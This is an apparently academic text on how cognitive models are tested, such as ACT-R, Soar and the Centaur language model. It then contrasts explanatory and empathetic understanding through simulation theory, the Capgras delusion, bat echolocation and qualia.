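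*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* objects more generally that neither response times nor verbal reports can help us choose between models unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state. For example, if the brain carried out "add 27" in a completely different way each time, we would have no reason to expect 64 additions to take twice as long as 32. The evidence therefore depends on an assumption about the brain, but we can test that assumption. If people's response times did rise in proportion to the number of additions, that would be some evidence that each addition was the same kind of event.

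### What belongs to the fixed architecture

The column method requires knowing that 7 × 2 is 14. One person may remember this, while another adds 7 and 7. Both use the column method, but their basic operations differ. Zenon Pylyshyn therefore held that strong equivalence requires the same basic operations as well as the same procedure. He called the set of operations built into a system its functional architecture, and compared it to a programming language. We can explain a program by its commands, but we have to look at the machine to explain the commands themselves.

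Pylyshyn also proposed a test for whether a process belongs to this fixed architecture. If the process changes in a way that makes sense given what the person believes or wants, it doesn't belong, because reasoning must be influencing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the process that produces the illusion passes the test.

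Kosslyn found that people took longer to scan longer distances across a mental image. Pylyshyn thought this delay didn't come from a built-in property of images. When he asked people to imagine a light going out at one place and coming on at another, the extra time for longer distances disappeared. If the delay were built in, a different instruction shouldn't have removed it. A defender of images could reply that people did a different task, one that didn't involve scanning.

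The test is better at ruling out a process as basic than at confirming that it is. Beliefs can change what someone sees by changing where she looks, without affecting how her visual system works. And a process that beliefs don't affect may still consist of many simpler steps, as both of Marr and Poggio's stereo algorithms do.

### Newell's complaint and unified architectures

In 1973 Newell complained that psychology was playing a game of twenty questions with nature. Researchers would discover an effect, run experiments to decide whether the process behind it was serial or parallel, or conscious or unconscious, and then move on to another effect. He admired many of the experiments but didn't think the answers would ever add up to an account of the mind. He also warned that people can do the same task by different methods, so their averaged data may not describe any of them. In Fific's reanalysis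 of memory search, for example, some people seemed to search serially and others in parallel.

Newell's remedy was to build complete models that could do many tasks with the same mechanisms. He, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began developing one, Soar, in the early 1980s. Soar treats every task as a search through possible states. If its rules can't determine the next step, it creates a subgoal of choosing one and stores the result as a new rule.

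John Anderson's ACT-R has separate modules for vision, movement, memory and goals. Each module makes a small amount of information available to a central set of rules, and only one rule can act at a time, taking about 50 milliseconds. How quickly memory can retrieve a fact depends on its activation *B*:

*B* = ln(Σⱼ *t*ⱼ^(−0.5)) and retrieval time = *F*e^(−*B*)

Here *t*ⱼ is the time in seconds since each past use of the fact, and *F* sets the overall speed. If someone has used a fact once, 100 seconds ago, and *F* is 0.1, the sum is 0.1 and retrieval takes 1 second. If they also used it 4 seconds ago, the sum is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and retrieval takes 0.17 seconds. Anderson based the equation on his rational analysis of memory, and modellers use it, usually with the same exponent, for tasks ranging from word lists to arithmetic.

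An equation like this excludes some possible results. Between uses, every *t*ⱼ increases, so retrieval can only get slower. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of case to argue that a unified theory should be unable to fit some data. It points out that no serious theory allows memories to become more available just because time has passed.

These architectures are still flexible, because a modeller has to write new rules for each task and can adjust *F*. What *F* measures may also be unclear. *Capturing Dynamic Performance in a Cognitive Model* (van der Velde et al., 2022) compares ACT-R with another model of response times and interprets *F* as a measure of how cautious people are. If this is right, someone who responds slowly may still have a good memory.

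### Checking a model before trusting it

A model that fits the data is weak evidence for an architecture if a rival model fits just as well, so researchers should compare several. They should also check that the data are sufficient to estimate the model's parameters, the numbers they adjust to make it fit. To do this, they simulate data using known parameter values, fit the model to the simulated data, and check whether the estimates match the known values.

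Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, and a model estimates each machine's value *V*. After a reward *r*, the estimate for the chosen machine changes by α(*r* − *V*), where α is the speed of learning. Choices depend on β*V*, where β is how strongly the estimates influence them. A fast learner might have α = 0.5 and β = 2, and a slow one α = 0.2 and β = 5. If *V* starts at 0 and a machine pays out 1, β*V* is 1 for both learners, so their choice probabilities are the same. After a second payout, β*V* is 1.5 for the fast learner and 1.8 for the slow one. An experiment with only one payout per machine could not distinguish them, however many people took part.

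The same procedure works for whole models. If researchers simulate data from one model and their comparison method selects another, they shouldn't trust the method's results on data from real people. Popov (2023) argues for a much higher standard for theories of memory, which is that they make precise predictions for each person in any new task without adjusting parameters to fit that task. No current theory meets this standard, but it would prevent researchers from rescuing a theory by adjusting its parameters after every experiment.

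A model must also be able to finish in time. Iris van Rooij argued in 2008 that this requirement rules out many theories of what people compute. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people choose the most coherent way to accept or reject their beliefs. With 60 beliefs there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 36 years. A cleverer method may be much faster in many cases, but computer scientists think no method is fast in every case.

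A researcher can defend the model by finding a restriction that makes the task easy, such as a limit on how many beliefs conflict, and then checking whether people's beliefs satisfy it. This defence makes a testable claim about the situations people face. Saying that people only approximate the best answer is vaguer and weaker, because Van Rooij points out that approximating it can be just as hard as finding it.

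### Does Centaur explain anything?

Centaur is a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on data from 160 experiments, each written out in words (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). The data contain about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

For participants left out of the training, Centaur gave a geometric mean probability of about 64 per cent to the choices people made, compared with 57 per cent for specialised cognitive models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. It beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments. It also beat them on a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and on a slot-machine task with three machines, although the data included no other task with exactly three.

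Some of this success may have little to do with understanding the tasks. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always choose J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four. When they deleted everything except the previous choices, it still outperformed the cognitive models on two.

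The instruction to choose J isn't a very good test, because Centaur is meant to predict a participant, and one who has already pressed other keys clearly isn't following that instruction. The result with only the previous choices is more informative, since it shows how much habits such as repeating or alternating can help predict someone's next choice. Centaur predicted better with the full text, so it also made some use of the other information.

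A model can also predict each choice well without producing realistic behaviour when it is simulated. Suppose someone chooses the left slot machine 50 times, then notices that the right one has started paying more and chooses it 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but if it is used to generate choices, it will never switch machines.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar problem in Centaur. When they fed its own choices back to it, it often adapted weakly after the better machine changed, and in some runs didn't adapt at all. In this test they compared it with a simple learning model, not with people. In another slot-machine task, they compared it with human data and found that it didn't reproduce how people's choices depend on the number of turns left. Binz and colleagues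 had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in that task and explored to a similar degree, so a model can match people on some measures and not on others.

Centaur fails more clearly on memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could recall lists of up to 64 perfectly in tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (Peters, 2025, *Large-scale models*). In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that even a model that behaved like a person in such tests might not explain why people behave as they do. Orr and colleagues agree, because Centaur doesn't propose any cognitive mechanisms. They think it could fit almost any regular data, including data from creatures whose memories improved with time.

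Accurate prediction can help researchers find an explanation, though these criticisms show that it isn't one itself. Binz and colleagues studied how people choose between two products rated by four experts. A language model generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The team then looked at choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this strategy didn't, and found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A strategy that weighed both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did, and it was simple enough to understand.

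*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) extended this with an automated system. Over 25 rounds, language models designed experiments, used Centaur as the participant, and rewrote whichever of two theories did worse. According to the best theory the system found, people consider the most reliable ratings first and stop if they find a large enough relative difference. Otherwise, they weigh up all the ratings.

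The team then tested this theory on ten human experiments that the system hadn't used. The theory's predictions of how often people chose each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for two classic theories. This was a single run on a task close to Centaur's training data, but it is good evidence that an imperfect predictor can lead to a theory that applies to people. The theory also specifies the order in which people consider ratings. Choice frequencies can't establish that order, so tracking where people look would be a better test.

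### What behaviour and physical traces can't reveal

Behaviour would remain inconclusive however long we tested a system. The mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any finite set of experiments on a machine's inputs and outputs, some other machine would have given the same results, although a further experiment could distinguish the two. Suppose a button turns a lamp on and off. After 1,000 presses, we still couldn't rule out a mechanism that stops working at press 1,001.

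Some differences are undetectable in any such experiment. For example, one lamp might have two internal states, on and off, while another has four that it cycles through, with the light off in the first and third and on in the second and fourth. Both lamps respond identically to every possible series of presses.

Moore also showed that if we know the maximum number of states a machine can have, and that it can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment can identify it, apart from redundant states like those in the second lamp. We can't set a useful limit on the number of states in a whole brain, but evidence from anatomy or memory tests can restrict what a theory may assume.

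In 2003, Sloman and the philosopher Ron Chrisley argued that some processes in a virtual machine may leave no trace in behaviour. For example, a computer could play chess against itself while someone used it to write a letter, without the game affecting the screen. Opening the machine might not help much, because working out a program from its physical traces (decompiling) may be too difficult in practice. Jonas and Kording's trouble with a chip of 3,510 transistors suggests how hard this could be for a brain.

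Some of what decompiling loses doesn't matter here. Two programs with different variable names can produce identical processor instructions, so the running machine is the same for both. The serious difficulty is finding the organisation that does affect how the system runs, which may be spread over billions of changing parts.

Pylyshyn replied to the complaint that one can model anything by saying that a model should satisfy severe empirical constraints of several kinds. Suppose we want to know how someone multiplies. Her correct answers are compatible with repeated addition, the column method and a memorised table. If she takes equally long over 27 × 32 and 27 × 64, she probably isn't adding repeatedly. If she can multiply any two three-digit numbers, a memorised table would need about a million entries, far too many to have learned. If she makes more carrying errors when she also has to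 remember a list of digits, she is probably using the column method and keeping the carries in working memory.

Someone could still design a machine that mimicked all these results by another method, but it would need a separate trick for each, whereas the column method explains them together. The same reasoning applies to models of reading aloud, where a single design has to fit normal reading times, readers' errors and the effects of brain damage.

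This evidence could never reveal a process that affected nothing else. Such a process would not help produce the capability, so an explanation of how someone reads "yacht" could leave it out. It might still matter to anyone who wanted to know everything going on in that person's mind.

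## Explanatory understanding and empathetic understanding

A psychologist who can read only Chinese could work out how people read "yacht" aloud, even though she can't do it herself. Fluent readers of English know what it is like to see the word and have its sound come to mind at once, but few could explain how this happens.

The psychologist would have explanatory understanding, which means knowing how a mechanism produces a capability or a state. Fluent readers can have empathetic understanding of one another, which means grasping another person's state by re-creating it, or something like it, in oneself.

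Suppose your friend's mother has died. You may feel sorry for your friend and want to help, which is sympathy, without knowing what she is going through. You may predict that she will cry at the funeral just from knowing that people usually do. If she says she took down the family photographs because they upset her, you can understand her reason without feeling anything. You understand her empathetically if you imagine the loss, feel something of what she feels, and recognise the feeling as hers. Without that recognition, you may only have caught her mood, which philosophers call emotional contagion.

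### Dilthey and Jaspers

The philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey drew a similar contrast in 1894. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey*, he held that we explain "through purely intellectual processes" but understand by using all the powers of the mind together. He thought the human sciences, such as history, should mainly seek understanding. For example, a historian might explain a famine by the rainfall, but draw on her own experience of fear and anger to understand why hungry people rioted.

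Karl Jaspers, a psychiatrist who later became a philosopher, applied the contrast to mental illness in his *General Psychopathology* of 1913. Some false beliefs grow out of a patient's mood in a way that other people can follow, as when someone with severe depression becomes convinced that he has ruined his family. But someone might also look at the tables in a café and suddenly become certain that the world is ending. A psychiatrist might find the cause of such a belief in the brain, but Jaspers thought she could not understand it through empathy, however much she learned about the patient.

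### Simulation theory and its rival

In 1986 Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently suggested that we achieve this kind of understanding by simulating other people, and Alvin Goldman became an influential early defender of the idea (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* gives the history). The rival view, called the "theory theory", is that we apply a largely unconscious theory of how minds work. If a man hops about clutching his foot and shouting, we infer that he is in pain from what we know about how people in pain behave. According to the same encyclopedia entry, a simulator doesn't need such general knowledge, because he reproduces the other person's mental processes in his own mind.

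Goldman's best-known example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two travellers reach the airport half an hour late for different flights. One learns that his plane left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. In their study, 96 per cent of people said the second man would be more upset. Probably few of these people had ever learned a principle about delayed flights, so it seems more likely that they imagined being each man. But a defender of the theory theory could reply that people knew a more general principle about near misses.

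Simulation theorists disagree about what the simulator does. On Goldman's version, you imagine how you would feel in your friend's situation, adjust for the differences between you, and attribute the result to her, so you must first be able to recognise your own mental states. On Gordon's version, you imagine being her. Suppose she nursed her mother through ten years of illness and felt partly relieved when her mother died. If you only imagined losing your own healthy mother, you would get your friend's state wrong.

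Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, warns that the two theories may be hard to tell apart. Suppose a woman could briefly disconnect her heart and feed it pretend inputs. To find out how a man's heart would respond to three flights of stairs, she could give her own heart the matching inputs and see it speed up to 120 beats a minute. She would need no knowledge of physiology, but the answer would be reliable only if their hearts were similar in the relevant ways.

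However, the structure of her heart would play the role of a theory. If her heart muscle weakened, a whole group of her predictions would change together, just as they would if she revised one principle in a written theory of hearts. On one account of unconscious knowledge, this is enough for her to have the theory. The dispute could then be mostly about what we call a theory.

Heal avoids this problem by making simulation a claim about people's abilities instead of their inner mechanisms. On her view, the ability to think about someone's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about the subject of those thoughts. To predict what a friend will conclude from a railway timetable, you have to think about trains. A theory that made the same prediction would need to specify which of the friend's many other beliefs were relevant. Artificial intelligence researchers had struggled for decades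 with this difficulty, a form of the frame problem, and the theory theory implies that small children have already solved it. A simulator can instead use her own sense of what is relevant.

Many researchers now think people use both methods. The argument that follows requires only that simulation is one of them.

### How explanation and empathy can come apart

If empathy works by simulation, there is a fairly simple argument that someone can have either kind of understanding without the other:

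1. We understand someone empathetically by re-creating her state, or something like it, in ourselves.
2. We can do this only if our architecture is similar enough to hers.
3. We can explain how her architecture produces the state without having a similar one.
4. We can re-create the state without knowing how any architecture produces it.

The first three premises imply that we could explain a state without being able to empathise with it, and the fourth implies the reverse.

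How similar two architectures must be depends on what the simulation is for. To predict someone's answer to 27 × 32, you can use any correct multiplication method, because weak equivalence is enough. To know what it is like for her to lose track of the carried 1, you probably have to use the column method too, which is closer to strong equivalence.

People can empathize with a friend's grief without being able to explain how grief works, as they did for thousands of years before anyone knew about neurons. Conversely, someone who has never lost anyone could understand Sloman's proposal that grief involves a partial loss of control over attention.

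In the Capgras delusion, a person believes that someone close to them, often a husband or wife, has been replaced by an identical-looking impostor. When we see a familiar face, we normally recognise the person and our body also responds emotionally, which experimenters can measure as a slight increase in sweating. In 1990 the psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young suggested that people with the delusion have lost only the emotional response, so a man sees that a woman looks exactly like his wife but feels that she is a stranger.

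This would make Capgras the reverse of an already known condition, in which some people with brain damage can't recognise faces but still sweat more when they see familiar ones. In 1997 Ellis, Young and colleagues tested five people with the Capgras delusion and found, as predicted, that they sweated no more at familiar faces than at unfamiliar ones.

The explanation is incomplete, because some patients with frontal lobe damage also lack the emotional response but don't think anyone is an impostor. Max Coltheart and others therefore proposed a second fault, in the ability to reject an implausible belief.

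Most people can probably imagine a familiar face suddenly feeling strange. They would find it much harder to imagine deciding that their wife is an impostor and still believing it when she, the doctors and the children all say otherwise. Jaspers's limit therefore seems to fall between the strange feeling and the belief. Ellis and Young's explanation of the delusion also moved that limit, because it suggested what to imagine.

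A bat's echolocation is the hardest of the three cases to understand empathetically. The bat calls and listens for echoes. An echo from an insect one metre away returns after about 6 milliseconds, so the delay indicates the distance. If the bat approaches the insect at 5 metres a second, a call at 60,000 hertz returns nearly 1,800 hertz higher, so the change in pitch indicates the speed of approach. In the mustached bat, separate areas of the cortex process the delay and the change in pitch, according to Oxford University Press' *Box Extension 14.1*.

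Big brown bats can distinguish echo delays that differ by tens of microseconds (Acoustics Today, 2017). Twenty microseconds corresponds to about 3 millimetres of distance. The tuning of single neurons in their auditory cortex is far coarser, at milliseconds or tens of milliseconds, and one millisecond corresponds to 17 centimetres. Researchers still have much to explain, but they learned this without having sonar like a bat's.

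### Whether empathy needs a copy, and how close a match

In *Empathy without Simulation*, Ratcliffe rejects the first premise. He agrees with the objection that you can hardly replicate a grieving friend's experience when the loss is hers and not yours. He looks instead at how clinicians describe empathy. The therapist Carl Rogers wrote of sensing a client's anger as if it were one's own, but "without ever losing the 'as if' quality".

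For Ratcliffe, empathy begins when the therapist stops assuming that the patient experiences the world as she does. They then explore the differences together. Realising that someone's experience is unlike one's own can itself be empathy, even if the difference remains. The therapist may also notice connections in the patient's life that he has missed, so her understanding need not be a copy of his.

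Ratcliffe recognises that this could become an argument about a word. If empathetic understanding means re-creating a state, the first premise is true by definition. But his examples show another way to learn about someone's experience. It requires less similarity because the other person can correct mistakes, so it wouldn't work with a bat, which can't answer questions.

The second premise is also less strict than it may sound. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) argued that only someone "sufficiently similar" to another creature can adopt its point of view, but he added that similarity comes in degrees. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane and listening to the echoes. Someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine, roughly, what a bat's much finer sonar is like. Eric Schwitzgebel and Michael Gordon have argued that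 sighted people also use echoes, usually without noticing.

The gap can also be wide between members of one species. Nagel's example is a person born deaf and blind. *Empathy, Like-mindedness, and Autism* (Dinishak, 2023) points out that philosophers usually describe the similarity that empathy needs as shared beliefs, desires and values. Many autistic people also differ from others in how they sense things and control their movements. Matt, who is autistic, remembers being terrified as a child in a drive-through car wash because the brushes sounded like machine-gun fire. Someone who imagined sitting in the car with her own hearing would find nothing to fear, even if she shared all his beliefs and desires.

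Dinishak notes that the theory theory depends on similarity too. If we learn how behaviour relates to feelings by watching people with typical hearing, our theory will also fail to predict Matt's terror. We could add a principle about sensitive hearing to the theory, but we can't choose to hear as he does.

### The bat's point of view

According to Nagel, a creature is conscious if "there is something that it is like to be that organism". He thought bats were conscious, but that we could imagine little of their experience. If we imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, we learn only what it would be like for us to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

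The philosopher Kathleen Akins thought we could learn more from the science. In her 1993 paper *What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, she describes the bat's sonar in detail and asks what sort of experience it could support. She was arguing partly against Richard Dawkins, who had suggested that bats "see" with echoes because they need the same kind of internal model of objects in space as we do.

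*Looking at Bats* (Salzani, 2022) describes Akins's argument. Most bats' sonar reaches only about three metres, and a hunting bat searches, approaches and catches in much the same way every time. Akins imagines a tiny pilot in the bat's brain, the "wingflapper", who steers by dials that display the insect's distance, direction and so on. The pilot doesn't need to picture the world outside. The bat doesn't even need a pilot, because a fairly simple control system could connect the dials directly to the wings. Akins concludes that the bat probably doesn't represent objects at all, and so "may not have a point of view".

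This goes well beyond the evidence. Salzani objects that Akins considered only one activity in one species, the mustached bat, and ignored bats' social lives and vision. *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* argues that a fuller survey of what bats can sense makes them look much less like automatons. It also seems possible to have an experience without representing objects. For example, someone half asleep may hear a buzzing before she hears it as coming from anything.

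The separate areas of the mustached bat's cortex don't settle the dispute with Dawkins either. People also have a cortical area that specialises in visual motion, yet they see moving objects rather than seeing objects and motion separately.

Akins's method is more modest and more convincing. If an animal's senses can't detect a difference, that difference can't appear in its experience of the world. Monkeys can't detect infrared light, for example, so two scenes that differ only in infrared must look the same to them. *Strong Neurophilosophy* calls this inference trivial because almost everyone accepts it, but it does show us facts about an animal's point of view from its mechanism alone.

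Inferring that a difference does appear in experience is riskier. Some people with damage to V1 can point to lights they say they can't see, so a brain can use information without the person being aware of it. The delay experiments show how finely a bat's brain distinguishes distances, but not whether the bat is aware of differences of 3 millimetres.

Nagel wouldn't reject this research. At the end of his 1974 paper, he called for an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences in terms that creatures incapable of having them could understand. He thought it might capture the structure of an experience, though not everything about it. Much later, in *Objective bat phenomenology*, Nagel protested that a critic had misrepresented him as ruling out any knowledge of a bat's experience. He wrote that discoveries about bats' experiences were exactly the sort he had envisioned.

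He objects that a physical explanation of experience leaves something out. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as an electrical discharge. He wouldn't know how it looks to us, but that doesn't matter, because lightning is distinct from its appearance to humans. An experience can't be separated from how it seems to the one having it. If we set aside how sonar seems to the bat in order to describe it more objectively, we set aside what we wanted to explain.

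How serious this is depends on what we are trying to explain. An account of delays, pitch changes and wing movements could fully explain how the bat catches insects in the dark. Nagel accepts that experiences affect behaviour and that we can describe their function. But as an explanation of the experience itself, the same account is incomplete unless it also explains why the bat's processing feels like anything.

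Nagel didn't conclude that experiences aren't physical. In a footnote, he suggests why they might seem separate from the brain even if they aren't. We imagine a brain state by imagining that we see it, but we imagine pain by putting ourselves into a state slightly like pain. Because we can always use the imagination in one of these ways without the other, it seems to us that either state could occur alone. Explanatory and empathetic understanding may therefore be two ways of understanding the same state, although people who have both may still feel that the explanation has missed something.

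### States that only their owner can describe

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks, "qualia." They often describe qualia as private and ineffable, meaning that words can't convey them. Some philosophers reply that nothing could have all the properties attributed to qualia, so qualia don't exist. Sloman and Chrisley respond differently, by explaining why experiences seem impossible to share.

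In *Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia*, Chrisley and Sloman (2016) argue that qualia exist but are not what they seem. On their account, qualia are properties of states in a virtual machine running on the brain, and these states cause us to think and talk about qualia. Some architectures can monitor the intermediate stages of their own perception. For example, if you screw up your eyes and the room blurs, you can tell that you have changed and the room hasn't. Other stages may be overwritten too quickly to notice, or may control fast movements without leaving any record.

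A 2003 paper described how such a system might come to have states that it could not fully describe to anyone else. For example, two robots, A and B, might each sort their own internal states into categories without outside help. If A puts one of its states into a category it calls K7, the meaning of "K7" depends on A's other categories, which developed from A's history. B has its own categories.

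The robots can agree on how to use "red" by looking at the same tomatoes and correcting each other. But they can't both inspect the state that A calls K7, so they can't agree on what "K7" means. Sloman and Chrisley argue that this would be true even if the robots had identical designs and histories. An engineer who had the design could still explain when K7 occurs, what it does, and why A can't tell B what it is like.

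This would explain why a creature might insist that its experiences were private. Someone who agrees with Nagel could still ask whether it is like anything for A to be in K7. Sloman and Chrisley recognise that critics may accuse them of changing the subject. They reply that people in ancient times had false beliefs about gold but were still talking about the same metal as we are, because that metal led them to use the word. Similarly, "qualia" could refer to whatever states lead us to talk about qualia, even if our beliefs about those states are wrong.

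The comparison works if experiences can differ from how they seem, as gold can. Nagel assumes they can't, at least in the respect that matters. Neither side has found an experiment that would decide between them.

### Justifying a thought and explaining it computationally

Giving someone's reasons is closely related to empathy, because both rely on what we share with the other person. Drawing on earlier work by Chater and Mike Oaksford, Chater and Pickering (1997) argue in *Two Projects for Understanding the Mind* that giving reasons is a completely different project from computational explanation. We can understand a woman's decision to move house if we know she believes that her neighbourhood is dangerous and that she can afford a better one. Nobody has to add that people prefer not to be robbed, because speaker and listener both know it. A computer program would need all of this background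 built in.

According to Chater and Pickering, no aspect of thought has both kinds of explanation. Explanation by reasons applies only where people use general knowledge, and computational explanation works only where they don't. Computational explanation works for chess, which has fixed rules and a limited set of moves. But someone who has lost her house key may need to know whether the neighbours are on holiday, and almost any other fact could matter too. A program that used some of this knowledge would need access to all of it, and attempts to write it all down had failed.

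Morris and Richardson had challenged an earlier version of this claim in 1995. They thought it defined folk psychology and cognitive science too narrowly. They also compared the simple problems in artificial intelligence to the fruit flies and bacteria that geneticists study before moving on to more complex organisms. They cited problem solving, scientific discovery and reasoning as examples of progress. Chater and Pickering replied that the successes involved only the parts of these tasks that don't depend on general knowledge, so researchers couldn't expect to work up from them gradually.

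Morris and Richardson now seem to have been right about the principle. Language models answer open-ended questions using general knowledge that nobody wrote down as rules. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku relied partly on the step from Dallas to Texas when it answered "Austin". That step is also part of a good reason for the answer, since Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, so one piece of thinking can have both kinds of explanation.

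Chater and Pickering were right about the difficulty, though. Having a machine that uses general knowledge doesn't yet explain how it does so, and nobody can trace a decision to move house the way researchers traced the answer about Dallas.

### How each kind of understanding misleads

Empathy is quick and requires no equipment, and it can reveal what matters to someone before she has said anything. It typically goes wrong when people project their own architecture onto someone who has a different one. An autistic person may walk away mid-conversation because she has trouble starting and stopping movements. An observer who imagines doing the same will probably conclude that she wanted to get away. People make a similar mistake when they believe a language model's explanation that it carried the 1, because that is how they would have done the sum.

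Empathy can also mislead when the two people are very similar. Chater and Pickering describe a 1962 experiment in which Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with adrenaline and left them with an actor who behaved sullenly or playfully. People who knew what the drug would do behaved normally. Those who didn't know tended to become angry or giddy. Someone who empathised with an angry participant would have shared his irritation but overlooked the injection as a cause. Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence about emotion in general.

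Explanation avoids this mistake because it doesn't rely on the investigator's own reactions. It is also more useful for finding out what to repair or predicting what a drug or an injury will do. But it can leave out what matters most to the person. A doctor who knew everything about the missing emotional response in Capgras might still not realise how frightening it is to live with someone you think has replaced your wife.

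Leaving out the subject's point of view can also make an explanation worse, because researchers may not know what they have to explain. Dinishak quotes Tito Mukhopadhyay, an autistic man who communicates by typing, on how he learned to point. He had very little sensation of his body, so he had to learn to control his shoulder, then his elbow, and then to fold his other fingers away. Someone watching him fail to point might have thought he didn't understand the request. His description gives researchers a reason to test his sense of where his arm is, which few people would think of if they only imagined pointing themselves.
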